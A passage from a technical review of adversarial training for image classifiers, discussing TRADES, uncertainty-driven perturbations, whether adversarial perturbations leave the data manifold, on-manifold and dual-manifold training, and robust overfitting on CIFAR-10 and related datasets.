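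Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) drew a larger version with ten panels in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*. The top row shows toy data before perturbation and after perturbation by PGD, TRADES, feature scattering, and their own method, ATLD, which perturbs inputs to shift the distribution of latent features. The bottom row shows the decision boundary after training on each version of the data. In their reading, PGD and TRADES completely corrupt the data manifold, feature scattering preserves part of it but produces a boundary that isn't smooth, and ATLD produces a nearly optimal boundary.

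This paper, too, leaves out the data distribution, the model and the budget. Without the distribution, a reader cannot work out where the optimal boundary lies. The budget matters just as much. In the circular example, suppose the two classes are thin rings at radii 0.5 and 1.5. A budget of ε = 0.4 moves them to 0.9 and 1.1, still in the right order, but ε = 0.6 makes them swap places, and any model trained on them learns the classes backwards. If a panel shows PGD ruining the data, the cause may be a fault of PGD or just a budget larger than half the gap between the classes.

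Qian and colleagues attribute the bias to the labels, and argue that ATLD's examples avoid it because ATLD computes them without labels. Their TRADES panel is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because TRADES also computes its perturbations without the true labels.

### TRADES and other perturbations without true labels

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES. They split a model's error under attack into its ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the share of points that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. TRADES trains the model f to minimise

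L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ within ε of x.

The true label y appears only in the first term, which uses the unperturbed input. The perturbation maximises the disagreement between the model's predictions at x and at x′. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this disagreement as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At x′ = x the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so the search starts from x plus a little random noise and then takes PGD steps.

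With two classes, the predictions before and after a perturbation disagree most when the perturbation points toward the boundary. For example, if a point has a score gap of 3, the model gives the predicted class a probability of 95%. Lowering the gap to 0 produces a KL divergence of 0.50, whereas raising it to 6 produces only 0.10. The divergence keeps growing beyond the boundary, so the perturbation can push the point across it.

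A short gradient search can miss this maximum. In a linear model with two classes, if the starting noise raises the score gap, every later step raises it further. Half of the arrows would therefore point away from the boundary, even though the quantity that TRADES maximises is greatest for a step toward it.

Another way to drop the label is to use the model's own prediction instead. In *Adversarial Training with Ladder Networks*, Maroñas Molano, Albiol Colomer and Paredes Palacios (2017) did this to perturb unlabelled images, and illustrated it with a drawing of two Gaussian classes that move toward the boundary and thus toward each other. Their description of the drawing gives no variances, model or budget. They expect such perturbations to resemble random noise early in training, when the predictions are poor, and to push points toward the boundary once the network has learned.

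Using the predicted label instead of the true label changes the arrows only for misclassified points. These points then move toward the boundary and their own class instead of deeper into the wrong region.

Models trained with perturbations that pull data toward the boundary can still be robust. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES under 20 PGD steps, against 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, Qian and colleagues list 53.1% for TRADES and 44.0% for standard adversarial training. TRADES changes the training objective as well as the perturbation, so these figures do not isolate the effect of computing the perturbation without the label.

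### Uncertainty-driven perturbations

Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, proposed a perturbation that heads for the boundary and tends to stop there. It maximises the entropy of the model's prediction,

H(x) = −Σ p_k log p_k, summed over all classes k.

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, it peaks at log 2, or 0.69, on the decision boundary.

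A comparison of gradients shows how closely this perturbation follows the ordinary one. Let f(x) be the score of the positive class minus that of the negative class, and let p₊ and p₋ be their probabilities. Then

∇H = −f(x) · p₊p₋ · ∇f,

while the loss gradient is −y · q · ∇f, where q is the probability of the wrong class. For a correctly classified point, f(x) has the same sign as y, so the two gradients have the same direction. They part at the boundary. There f(x) changes sign and the entropy gradient turns around, but the loss gradient keeps pointing the same way.

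Suppose a positive example is at 0.30 on a line, the model's boundary is at 0, and the perturbation has a budget of 0.50 and a step size of 0.04. The loss-driven perturbation moves the example to −0.20. The uncertainty-driven one moves it to 0.02 after seven steps and then alternates between −0.02 and 0.02. If negative examples begin at −0.10, the loss-driven perturbation has placed a point labeled positive among them.

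A perturbed point's label becomes wrong, however, only if the point crosses the true border between the classes, which may differ from the model's boundary. The objection to loss-driven perturbations therefore applies where the budget exceeds half the local gap between classes.

With more than two classes, entropy can keep rising past the boundary. If the probabilities go from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the entropy grows from 0.94 to 1.09, even though the predicted class changes from the first to the second.

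During training, the algorithm picks a random number of entropy steps for each example, which spreads the perturbed points between their starting positions and the boundary. It then updates the weights as usual, using the true labels. A variant called UDPR adds the loss on the unperturbed example.

#### The Narrow Corridor and LMS-5 data

Pagliardini and colleagues built a two-class data set, the Narrow Corridor, in which the gap between the classes widens from the bottom left to the top right. In loss-driven training, a perturbation budget small enough for the narrow end leaves the boundary poorly placed at the wide end, and a larger one makes the model misclassify training points at the narrow end. PGD and TRADES both failed in this way. Uncertainty-driven training with twice their budget found a boundary close to the one with the largest margin. Further plots compare the methods at budgets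 from 0.05 to 0.45, with ten steps of size 0.05.

The other data set, LMS-5, comes from earlier research on simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on simple rules. Its horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes, but a boundary that relies on it has a smaller margin than necessary. PGD and TRADES could not recover the best boundary even at the largest budget that kept all labels valid. Uncertainty-driven training recovered it with a large budget. Pagliardini and colleagues do not describe the network they used for either data set.

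They also attacked fixed classifiers, the setup closest to a perturbation field. One plot shows a model based on Gaussian processes, a method known for good uncertainty estimates, attacked with a perturbation budget of 1. After 50 steps, many loss-driven points lay well inside the other class's region. The uncertainty-driven points had moved toward the boundary and into areas without data, but had not crossed the boundary. When they trained the same type of model on each kind of perturbation, the model trained on loss-driven points could no longer separate the classes, while the one trained on uncertainty-driven points kept a boundary similar to that learned from clean data.

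#### The max-margin result

Their theorem concerns points on a line, with class means μ₁ and μ₂ and the current boundary at ω. Each perturbed point lies at a random position between its original and ω, halfway on average. An idealised optimiser then picks a random position between two perturbed points, one from each class, and moves the boundary a fraction η of the way toward it. The expected new boundary is

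(1 − η/2) · ω + (η/2) · (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

On average, each round closes a fraction η/2 of the distance to the midpoint between the means, which is the largest-margin boundary in this symmetric setting. The budget ε does not appear in the formula. Loss-driven training fails once ε exceeds half the distance between the means, because the perturbed classes swap sides. Accuracy can then fall to zero.

The result shows that uncertainty-driven perturbations are safe at any budget in this setting, but not that they improve the margin. Without perturbation, the same optimiser would close a share η of the distance per round, twice as much as with it. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that standard training already finds the largest margin here, and their evidence for non-linear models is experimental.

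#### Results on images

They then trained image classifiers and tested them with AutoAttack. For each method, the table shows the model with the best average robust accuracy across the ℓ∞ budgets tested. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.03 is close to 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

| Data | Test budget | PGD | TRADES | Uncertainty-driven |
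|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no data augmentation | 0.01 | 62.7% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| | 0.03 | 31.2% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with data augmentation | 0.01 | 72.9% | – | 76.9% |
| | 0.03 | 47.6% | – | 37.1% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 75.7% | 72.9% | 79.3% |
| | 0.03 | 43.3% | 44.6% | 39.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 73.9% | 77.1% | 74.9% |
| | 0.2 | 58.3% | 55.1% | 49.6% |

Uncertainty-driven training did better than PGD at the small budget on every data set, but worse at the large one in three of four cases. With data augmentation (random changes such as flips and crops that enlarge the training set), it classified 87.5% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.8% for PGD, but was 10.5 points less robust at a budget of 0.03. A likely reason is that its perturbations stop at the boundary, some after only a few steps, so they seldom force the model to keep its prediction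 over the full budget.

Uncertainty-driven perturbations had a clearer advantage when Pagliardini and colleagues trained on only 5% of CIFAR-10 and perturbed latent features instead of pixels. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 52.5% with these perturbations, compared with 48.2% with ordinary training, 46.9% with TRADES and 37.3% with loss-driven perturbations. The paper reports no robust accuracy for these models.

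It is less certain that photographs resemble the Narrow Corridor at the usual budgets. Pagliardini and colleagues show that the distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour in another class varies widely, but this does not establish that a change of 8/255 ever exceeds half that distance. They also show that loss-driven perturbations make images unrecognisable while uncertainty-driven ones leave the subject visible, but they took 1,000 steps with no budget in that demonstration.

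All the perturbations in this section that do not use the true label, whether based on disagreement, the predicted class or entropy, still tend to move correctly classified points toward the decision boundary. To avoid this, a method must maximise a quantity that does not peak at or beyond the boundary.

### From the plane to images

A two-dimensional plot can prove that an effect is possible, but the size of the effect can depend on the number of dimensions. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), for instance, uses two-dimensional images to argue that adversarial examples arise wherever the boundary lies close to the data, in any number of dimensions. In d dimensions, however, the density factors of the circular example apply to d − 1 directions at once. With ten dimensions and a spherical boundary, the inner density falls to 0.5% of its old value instead of 56%, and the outer density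 rises 16-fold instead of 1.36-fold.

The choice of norm also matters far more in high dimensions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, study two classes on concentric spheres. The boundary most robust to ℓ2 perturbations runs midway between the spheres, but the one most robust to ℓ∞ perturbations does not. For radii of 0.5 and 1.5, their construction puts the ℓ∞ boundary within 0.46 of the inner circle in the plane, close to the midway distance of 0.5. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it comes within 0.025 of the inner sphere. In a two-dimensional plot, one boundary would therefore appear to serve both norms almost equally well.

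A flat drawing also has too few dimensions to show all the adversarial directions. *Beneficial Perturbation Network for designing general adaptive artificial intelligence systems* (2020) cites an estimate that these directions span about 25 dimensions for handwritten digits, and has to draw them as a fan of arrows.

The most serious gap is in the data manifold's codimension, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell stress. Codimension is the number of dimensions of the input space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. Toy data that fill the plane have a codimension of zero, so no arrow can leave the manifold. Photographs are thought to have a very high codimension, in which case perturbed training points cover little of the space around the manifold. Suppose the data lie on a flat two-dimensional surface, with just enough training points on a grid for balls of radius ε around them to cover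 it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound shows that these balls fill at most a fraction π/d of the region within ε of the surface, where d is the number of dimensions of the input space. For d = 100, that is 3.1%. A network may still classify the rest of the region correctly, but its training examples don't guarantee that it will.

The arrows may also point in a different direction than toy plots suggest. In the usual plot, the boundary passes between two clouds of points, and each arrow leads from one class toward the other. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that a network's boundary instead runs close along the data manifold, with shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary would then be perpendicular to the manifold. This would explain why a perturbation that makes a classifier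 label a cat as guacamole looks like random speckle rather than guacamole. Under this model, an arrow can reach the boundary without bringing the image any closer to real images of the other class.

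## Image classifiers: do perturbations leave the data manifold?

Zhang and Wang object to label-driven perturbations partly because these perturbations pull training images off the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface near which photographs are thought to lie. Nobody knows the true manifold, so every test of this claim on real images relies on an estimate of it, and the result can depend on the estimation method.

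### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

A smooth surface looks flat from close up, as the ground does to someone standing on it. Near a given image, a manifold with k dimensions is therefore roughly a flat k-dimensional space, called the tangent space. Let B be a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular unit vectors that span this space. A perturbation d then splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part:

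d_on = BBᵀd and d_off = d − d_on.

The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of d. For example, suppose the input space has three dimensions and the manifold is a horizontal plane. The perturbation (0.1, 0.2, 0.6) has an on-manifold part of (0.1, 0.2, 0), with length 0.22, and an off-manifold part of (0, 0, 0.6). The on-manifold part makes up 12% of the squared length.

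Most random directions also point away from a low-dimensional manifold. In n dimensions, a random perturbation has on average only k/n of its squared length in a given k-dimensional space, so it is about √(n/k) times as long as its on-manifold part. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 input values and a manifold of 128 dimensions, this ratio is 4.9, and the perturbation makes an angle of about 78 degrees with the manifold. A steep angle therefore shows that an attack favours off-manifold directions only if it is steeper than the angle of a random perturbation.

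### The dimpled manifold study

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Adi Shamir and two colleagues propose that during training, the decision boundary first moves quickly toward the data manifold and then slowly develops dimples. Shallow dimples are enough because the network's scores change steeply in the directions perpendicular to the manifold, where no training images constrain them.

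They watched this happen in a small network trained on points from a line in the plane, and again on points from a flat sheet in three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they instead measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary, which fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without falling further.

To test whether perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold of real images, they followed four steps:

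1. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from the code. The possible reconstructions form the estimated manifold. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder saw only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one saw only goldfish and white sharks.
2. They encoded a test image, changed each number in the code slightly, and recorded how the reconstruction changed. These changes span the estimated tangent space.
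3. They attacked the image with ℓ2 PGD, stopping as soon as the classifier made a mistake.
4. They projected the perturbation onto the tangent space and compared the lengths. They also measured how much of the change in the class scores the on-manifold part produced by itself.

In a further experiment, they confined every PGD step to the on-manifold or the off-manifold directions.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
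|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Code dimensions | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Effect of the on-manifold part alone | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed by an on-manifold attack, relative to ordinary PGD | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

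Attacks confined to off-manifold directions needed only 1% to 3% more distance than ordinary PGD.

The study's evidence is mainly the length ratio, because the other results can be roughly predicted from it. Suppose the class scores are roughly linear over such short distances and the perturbation follows their gradient. If the perturbation is R times as long as its on-manifold part, that part produces 1/R² of the effect, and an on-manifold attack has to go R times as far for the same effect. This predicts effects of 7%, 3% and 3%, and distances 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as long, all close to the measured values.

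Measured by the length ratio, CIFAR-10 perturbations point away from the manifold slightly more than random directions do, but MNIST and ImageNet perturbations point away less. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST may differ because a linear classifier can handle it. The measurements support Zhang and Wang's claim that perturbed images leave the manifold, since about 97% of the squared length of CIFAR-10 perturbations is off-manifold. But random noise would move images off the manifold almost as directly, so the pull toward the decision boundary is not needed to explain why they leave.

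The estimate of the manifold is also rough. The reconstructions were on average 2.1 away from the original images on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the PGD budgets were only 2, 0.5 and 2, so the average image was farther from the estimated manifold than the attack could move it. The method can still work if the autoencoder gets the directions right, and some examples suggest that it does. In one example, where PGD turned a plane into a ship, the on-manifold part coloured the grass blue like the sea, while the off-manifold part looked like noise.

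Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had already reported nearly perpendicular perturbations using other estimates. They created a data set called FONTS by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters in 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold exactly. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest image that the same letter and font could produce, and almost always got the original image back. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold with the flat space through an image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The adversarial example's distance from this space again matched the length of the perturbation. But a random direction in 784 dimensions would also have about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional space, so this test cannot detect a preference for off-manifold directions either.

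### Harmful perturbations on the manifold

A classifier can also make mistakes on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then ran a version of PGD that returned each point to its own sphere after every step, which kept it on the manifold and its label correct. This attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

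They also proved that rare errors have to be close to most points in high dimensions. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ and n is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23. When they repeated the experiment in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

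These spheres are very different from the presumed manifold of photographs. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, so only one direction at each point leads off it. The experiment shows that on-manifold errors can exist close to nearly every data point, but not how much those errors matter when most directions lead off the manifold.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, tested real images with two estimates of the manifold. For the first, they found the directions in which the training images of each class vary most and treated these as on-manifold. An attack limited to the top 500 directions reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for an attack limited to the 500 directions of least variation. Unrestricted PGD reduced it to about 5%. They also tested an adversarially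 trained model with 1,000 directions of each kind. Its accuracy was 58.7% under the high-variation attack and 66.4% under the low-variation one. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two labels, but the paper's conclusion fits only this order.)

This does not contradict the dimpled manifold study, because Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers of directions. Each on-manifold direction can be more harmful than an off-manifold one, but together they can still contribute little to a perturbation because there are so few of them. In the dimpled manifold study's MNIST figures, for example, the 16 on-manifold dimensions are 2% of the total but hold about 7% of the perturbation's squared length. The variance-based estimate is also crude, because it uses one flat space for an entire class, and a step within that space may not lead to a realistic image.

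Their second estimate was a generative model, which produces images from a latent code. They changed the code to raise the classifier's loss. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, this attack reduced accuracy to 3.4%, compared with 5.4% for PGD. On MNIST it was weaker, reducing accuracy to 10.7%, compared with 3.9% for PGD. The comparison is loose because a small change in the code can produce a large change in the pixels. The generator's reconstruction errors may also cause some of the classifier's mistakes.

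### Synthetic images with a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided having to estimate the manifold by drawing their own images. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. An image has 3,600 pixels but depends only on the positions of 100 points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions. The drawing program is differentiable, so PGD can move the points instead of changing the pixels directly. The true label can be recomputed after every attack.

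A standard image network trained on 66 million different images reached 98.75% accuracy. An ℓ2 pixel attack with a budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86%. The most effective of nine sizes of on-manifold attack reduced it only to 94.8%, so restricting the attack to the manifold eliminated over 90% of the errors. The two attacks' budgets are in different units, but a larger on-manifold budget would not have closed the gap, because large changes often altered the true label or made the curve in the image easier to classify.

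The remaining on-manifold errors tended to be on curves close to changing class, such as those with a barely visible crossing. Pixel attacks worked on almost any curve, including those with a large, obvious loop.

In a second test, Kindermans and Staats extended the training data beyond the manifold by adding random noise to the pixels. The noise had an average length of 4.8, or 32 times the pixel attack's budget. This training raised accuracy under the same attack from 12.86% to 92.84%, which is strong evidence that the network had failed off the manifold because it had no training data there. Noise had helped little in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, but that noise was no larger than the attack.

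Noise training may not work as well on photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the images, and doubled the attack budget to keep the change per pixel the same, the noise-trained model's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They also note that noise training had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where data are scarcer and labels can be ambiguous.

The amount of training data could explain why on-manifold attacks did so much less damage here than in the experiments on real images. Stutz and colleagues trained models on 250 to 40,000 images. With more data, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are essentially generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on realistic inputs outside the training data.

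### How adversarial training changes the direction

Most of these measurements use clean models, but adversarial training computes its perturbations against a model that is becoming more robust. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) tested whether this changes how far the perturbations leave the manifold. Kim, Seo and Jeon trained ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then applied an ℓ2 attack to each network, passed the adversarial images through an autoencoder-like generative model, and measured how far each image was from its reconstruction.

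On all three data sets, adversarial images made against adversarially trained networks were closer to their reconstructions than those made against normally trained networks. Training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues infer that adversarial training keeps the loss gradient closer to the image manifold, which would explain why these gradients look more meaningful to people. They suggest that adversarial training removes the boundary tilting described by Tanay and Griffin.

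The dimpled manifold model leads to the same prediction for a different reason. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which moves the boundary farther away in off-manifold directions but changes the on-manifold distance little. The on-manifold part of the gradient therefore becomes relatively larger.

The evidence from Kim and colleagues has two weaknesses. They measured the distance from an estimated manifold, not the share of the perturbation that leaves it. They also excluded attacks that failed to change the prediction. A robust network resists more attacks, so its results come from a smaller and probably less typical set of images.

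Perturbations against adversarially trained models still leave the manifold to some extent. Xiao and colleagues perturbed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images against such models and compared their variance in each direction with that of the clean images. The variance increased in the directions where clean images vary least, but not in those where they vary most.

Their theory predicts this pattern for data that follow a Gaussian distribution. Let λ be the variance of the data in some direction, and let L be the strength of a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Adversarial training then multiplies the variance that the model learns by

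1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)).

In Xiao and colleagues' theory, the attack lowers the probability that the model assigns to the data, so it pushes each point away from the class mean. With L = 10, a variance of 1 grows by a factor of 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 grows by a factor of 13.7. Perturbations of the linear classifier discussed earlier instead shift a whole class without changing its variance.

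An illustration like Zhang and Wang's, which uses a clean model, may thus exaggerate how far perturbations leave the manifold later in adversarial training.

### On-manifold training

If off-manifold perturbations make adversarial training harder, a developer could try perturbing the images along the manifold instead. Stutz and colleagues encode each training image as a latent code z, perturb the code, and decode the result. Their on-manifold training minimises

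the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), over all ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η ],

where dec is the decoder, ζ is the change to the code and η is its budget. They train a separate generative model for each class so that the decoded image should keep its label.

On FONTS, where the true manifold is known, on-manifold adversarial training clearly reduced test error, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller but still significant on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative model matched the data less well. Training on the shifts, rotations and other simple transformations that raised the loss most could recover the gain without a generative model.

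However, on-manifold training did not protect against ordinary pixel attacks. Combining it with standard adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images but reduced robustness to those attacks. Standard adversarial training could match the accuracy of ordinary training on FONTS, but it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images. Stutz and colleagues argue that the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the task.

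Yi, Lai and Li (2024) argue in *TART* that perturbations with large off-manifold parts change the decision boundary substantially and lower accuracy on clean images, which is close to Zhang and Wang's claim. They use estimated tangent directions to guide adversarial training. The FONTS results are consistent with the claimed harm but do not prove it, because on-manifold training changes both the direction of the perturbations and their size in pixels.

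The quality of the manifold estimate limits all of these methods. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) infers the geometry of each class from the distances between neighbouring images instead of using an autoencoder. It then projects perturbed images back onto the estimated surface.

### Dual manifold training

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) train a model on perturbations to both the latent code and the pixels. To remove uncertainty about the manifold, they first built a data set that lies exactly on a known one. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, then replaced each photograph with the closest match the generator could produce. The resulting data set has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images.

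On this data set, on-manifold training improved ordinary accuracy and robustness to on-manifold attacks, but pixel attacks still broke the model. Dual training also improved ordinary accuracy and was about as robust to ℓ∞ attacks as standard adversarial training. Against two attacks not used in training, an ℓ2 attack and simulated fog, it was about 10% more accurate. Lin and colleagues found similar improvements on the original photographs, which do not lie exactly on the generator's manifold.

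Xiao and colleagues ran the same comparison and reported these accuracies:

| Data | Training | Unperturbed | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| | Pixel perturbations | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| | Latent perturbations | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| | Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| | Pixel perturbations | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
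| | Latent perturbations | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| | Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Each kind of training mainly protects against the kind of attack used in it. Training on both lowers accuracy under pixel PGD by at most one point and greatly improves resistance to latent attacks. These tests did not use AutoAttack, so the models may be less robust to pixel attacks than the table shows.

Training with latent perturbations raised accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images by more than three points over ordinary training, but lowered it by nearly 13 points on CIFAR-10. Keeping perturbations on an estimated manifold therefore does not guarantee good accuracy on unperturbed images. One possible reason for the difference is that the CIFAR-10 generator produced less realistic images.

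### Projection with an autoencoder

Another approach keeps the pixel perturbations but tries to remove their off-manifold part before they reach the classifier. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, train an autoencoder on clean images, freeze it, and place it in front of the classifier. During adversarial training, PGD computes perturbations through both networks, and the classifier is trained on the autoencoder's output.

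On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Li and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.45% to 82.20%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 83.75% to 82.34%. These results assume the attacker does not know about the autoencoder. They acknowledge that an attacker who did could target both networks together, which would greatly weaken the defence. They propose keeping spare autoencoders and replacing the one in use if an attacker discovers it.

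The results suggest that the attacks were poorly matched to the defence. The model scored 79.21% under FGSM, a single-step attack, but 82.20% under AutoAttack, which should be much stronger. The gains were also far smaller under attacks transferred from other models, where adding the autoencoder to standard adversarial training changed accuracy by −1.4 to +5.2 points, depending on the attack, the source model and the length of training.

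It is also doubtful that this autoencoder represents a manifold. For CIFAR-10, it has three layers of three small filters each, about 250 parameters, and no narrow middle layer to force compression. It works more like an image filter than a model of what photographs look like. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses even simpler stand-ins for projection, such as resizing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels. The paper assumes that the off-manifold part dominates adversarial perturbations.

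Earlier defences that projected images onto a learned manifold failed against stronger attacks. Kindermans and Staats attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold, not to a flaw in the idea. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its projection method provides robustness even when attackers know about it. A projection defence must meet this condition before its scores can be compared with those of standard adversarial training, where the attacker has full access to the model.

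## The data distribution that PGD training produces on CIFAR-10

Comparing perturbed images with an estimated manifold shows where individual images end up, but not whether the images together make a worse training set. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) tests this by training new networks on images perturbed at different stages of PGD training. The later the stage, the worse the new network did on perturbed images it had not trained on.

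### Robust overfitting

Tian and Mao wanted to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data falls late in adversarial training while it keeps rising on training data. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented the effect on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

Ordinary training overfits much less than PGD training. A CIFAR-10 network can fit every clean training image and still misclassify only about 4% of test images. Tian and Mao report that after PGD training, the error under attack is almost zero on the training images but as much as 44.19% on the test images. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including data augmentation, but none alone did much better than early stopping, which ends training near the peak of robust accuracy.

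### Training a new network on the perturbed data

Let Q_t(x, y) be the image that PGD produces from x when it attacks the network at training step t. If (X, Y) is a random labelled example from the original data, the induced distribution at step t is the distribution of

(Q_t(X, Y), Y).

The network's error under attack on the original data equals its ordinary error on the induced distribution. Each weight update is therefore an ordinary training step on examples from this distribution, which then changes along with the network.

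The budget keeps the induced distribution close to the original. To test whether it still becomes harder to learn from, Tian and Mao followed four steps:

1. They trained a network with PGD and saved its weights at regular checkpoints.
2. They used each saved network to perturb both the training set and the test set, with the true labels.
3. They trained a new network from random weights on the perturbed training set, with no further attacks, until it made no training errors.
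4. They measured the new network's error on the perturbed test set.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used ten PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Those on a reduced ImageNet, built for the study with ten broad classes such as dogs and trucks, used a budget of 4/255. The experiments were repeated with five random seeds.

| Data | Checkpoints compared | New network's test error | Robust overfitting |
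|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 and 120 | 3.6% → 23.89% | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 and 120 | 19% → 48.99% | yes |
| Reduced ImageNet | 20 and 60 | 21.65% → 38.52% | yes |
| MNIST | whole run | stays low | no |

On the first three data sets, the error rose at about the time robust overfitting began, which was earlier on the reduced ImageNet than on the other two.

In a University of Ottawa thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Tian (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a smaller network and added two comparisons. The new network's test error was 4.13% on clean data and 6.06% on data perturbed against an untrained network. It rose to 11.38% with perturbations from epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and 24.89% with those from epoch 200. The budget was the same in all three perturbed cases, so the size limit alone cannot explain the rise, which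 depends on the state of the network under attack.

The exact figures are less certain than the trend. Elsewhere, the thesis reports an increase from 3.6% to 27.68% between epochs 80 and 120, which conflicts with its own figure of 11.38% for epoch 80 and with the earlier paper's 23.89%.

### Label leaking and a possible mismatch

The new network's error depends on more than how hard the images are. The attack uses the true label on the test images too, so the perturbations can leak it. This may be why the 3.6% error at checkpoint 80 is slightly below the usual error on clean images. Weaker leakage later in training could explain part of the rise in error, but not an error several times the clean one.

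A more serious problem is that the perturbed training and test sets may follow different distributions. Tian and Mao treat them as samples from one distribution, which would be correct if the saved network were independent of both sets, but PGD training has already fitted it to the training images. Late in training, the network resists attacks on nearly all of those images but fails on many test images, so PGD may alter the two sets differently. The new network would then be trained on one kind of perturbed image and tested on another. In that case, robust overfitting would be causing the rise in the new network's error, rather than the reverse.

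*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) provides some evidence of such a mismatch. A network's predictions on perturbed training images differed from its predictions on perturbed test images much more at the end of training than at the epoch with the best robust accuracy. A cleaner version of the induced distribution experiment would perturb only images that the saved network was not trained on, then split them into a training set and a test set for the new network.

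### Weight decay and the learning rate

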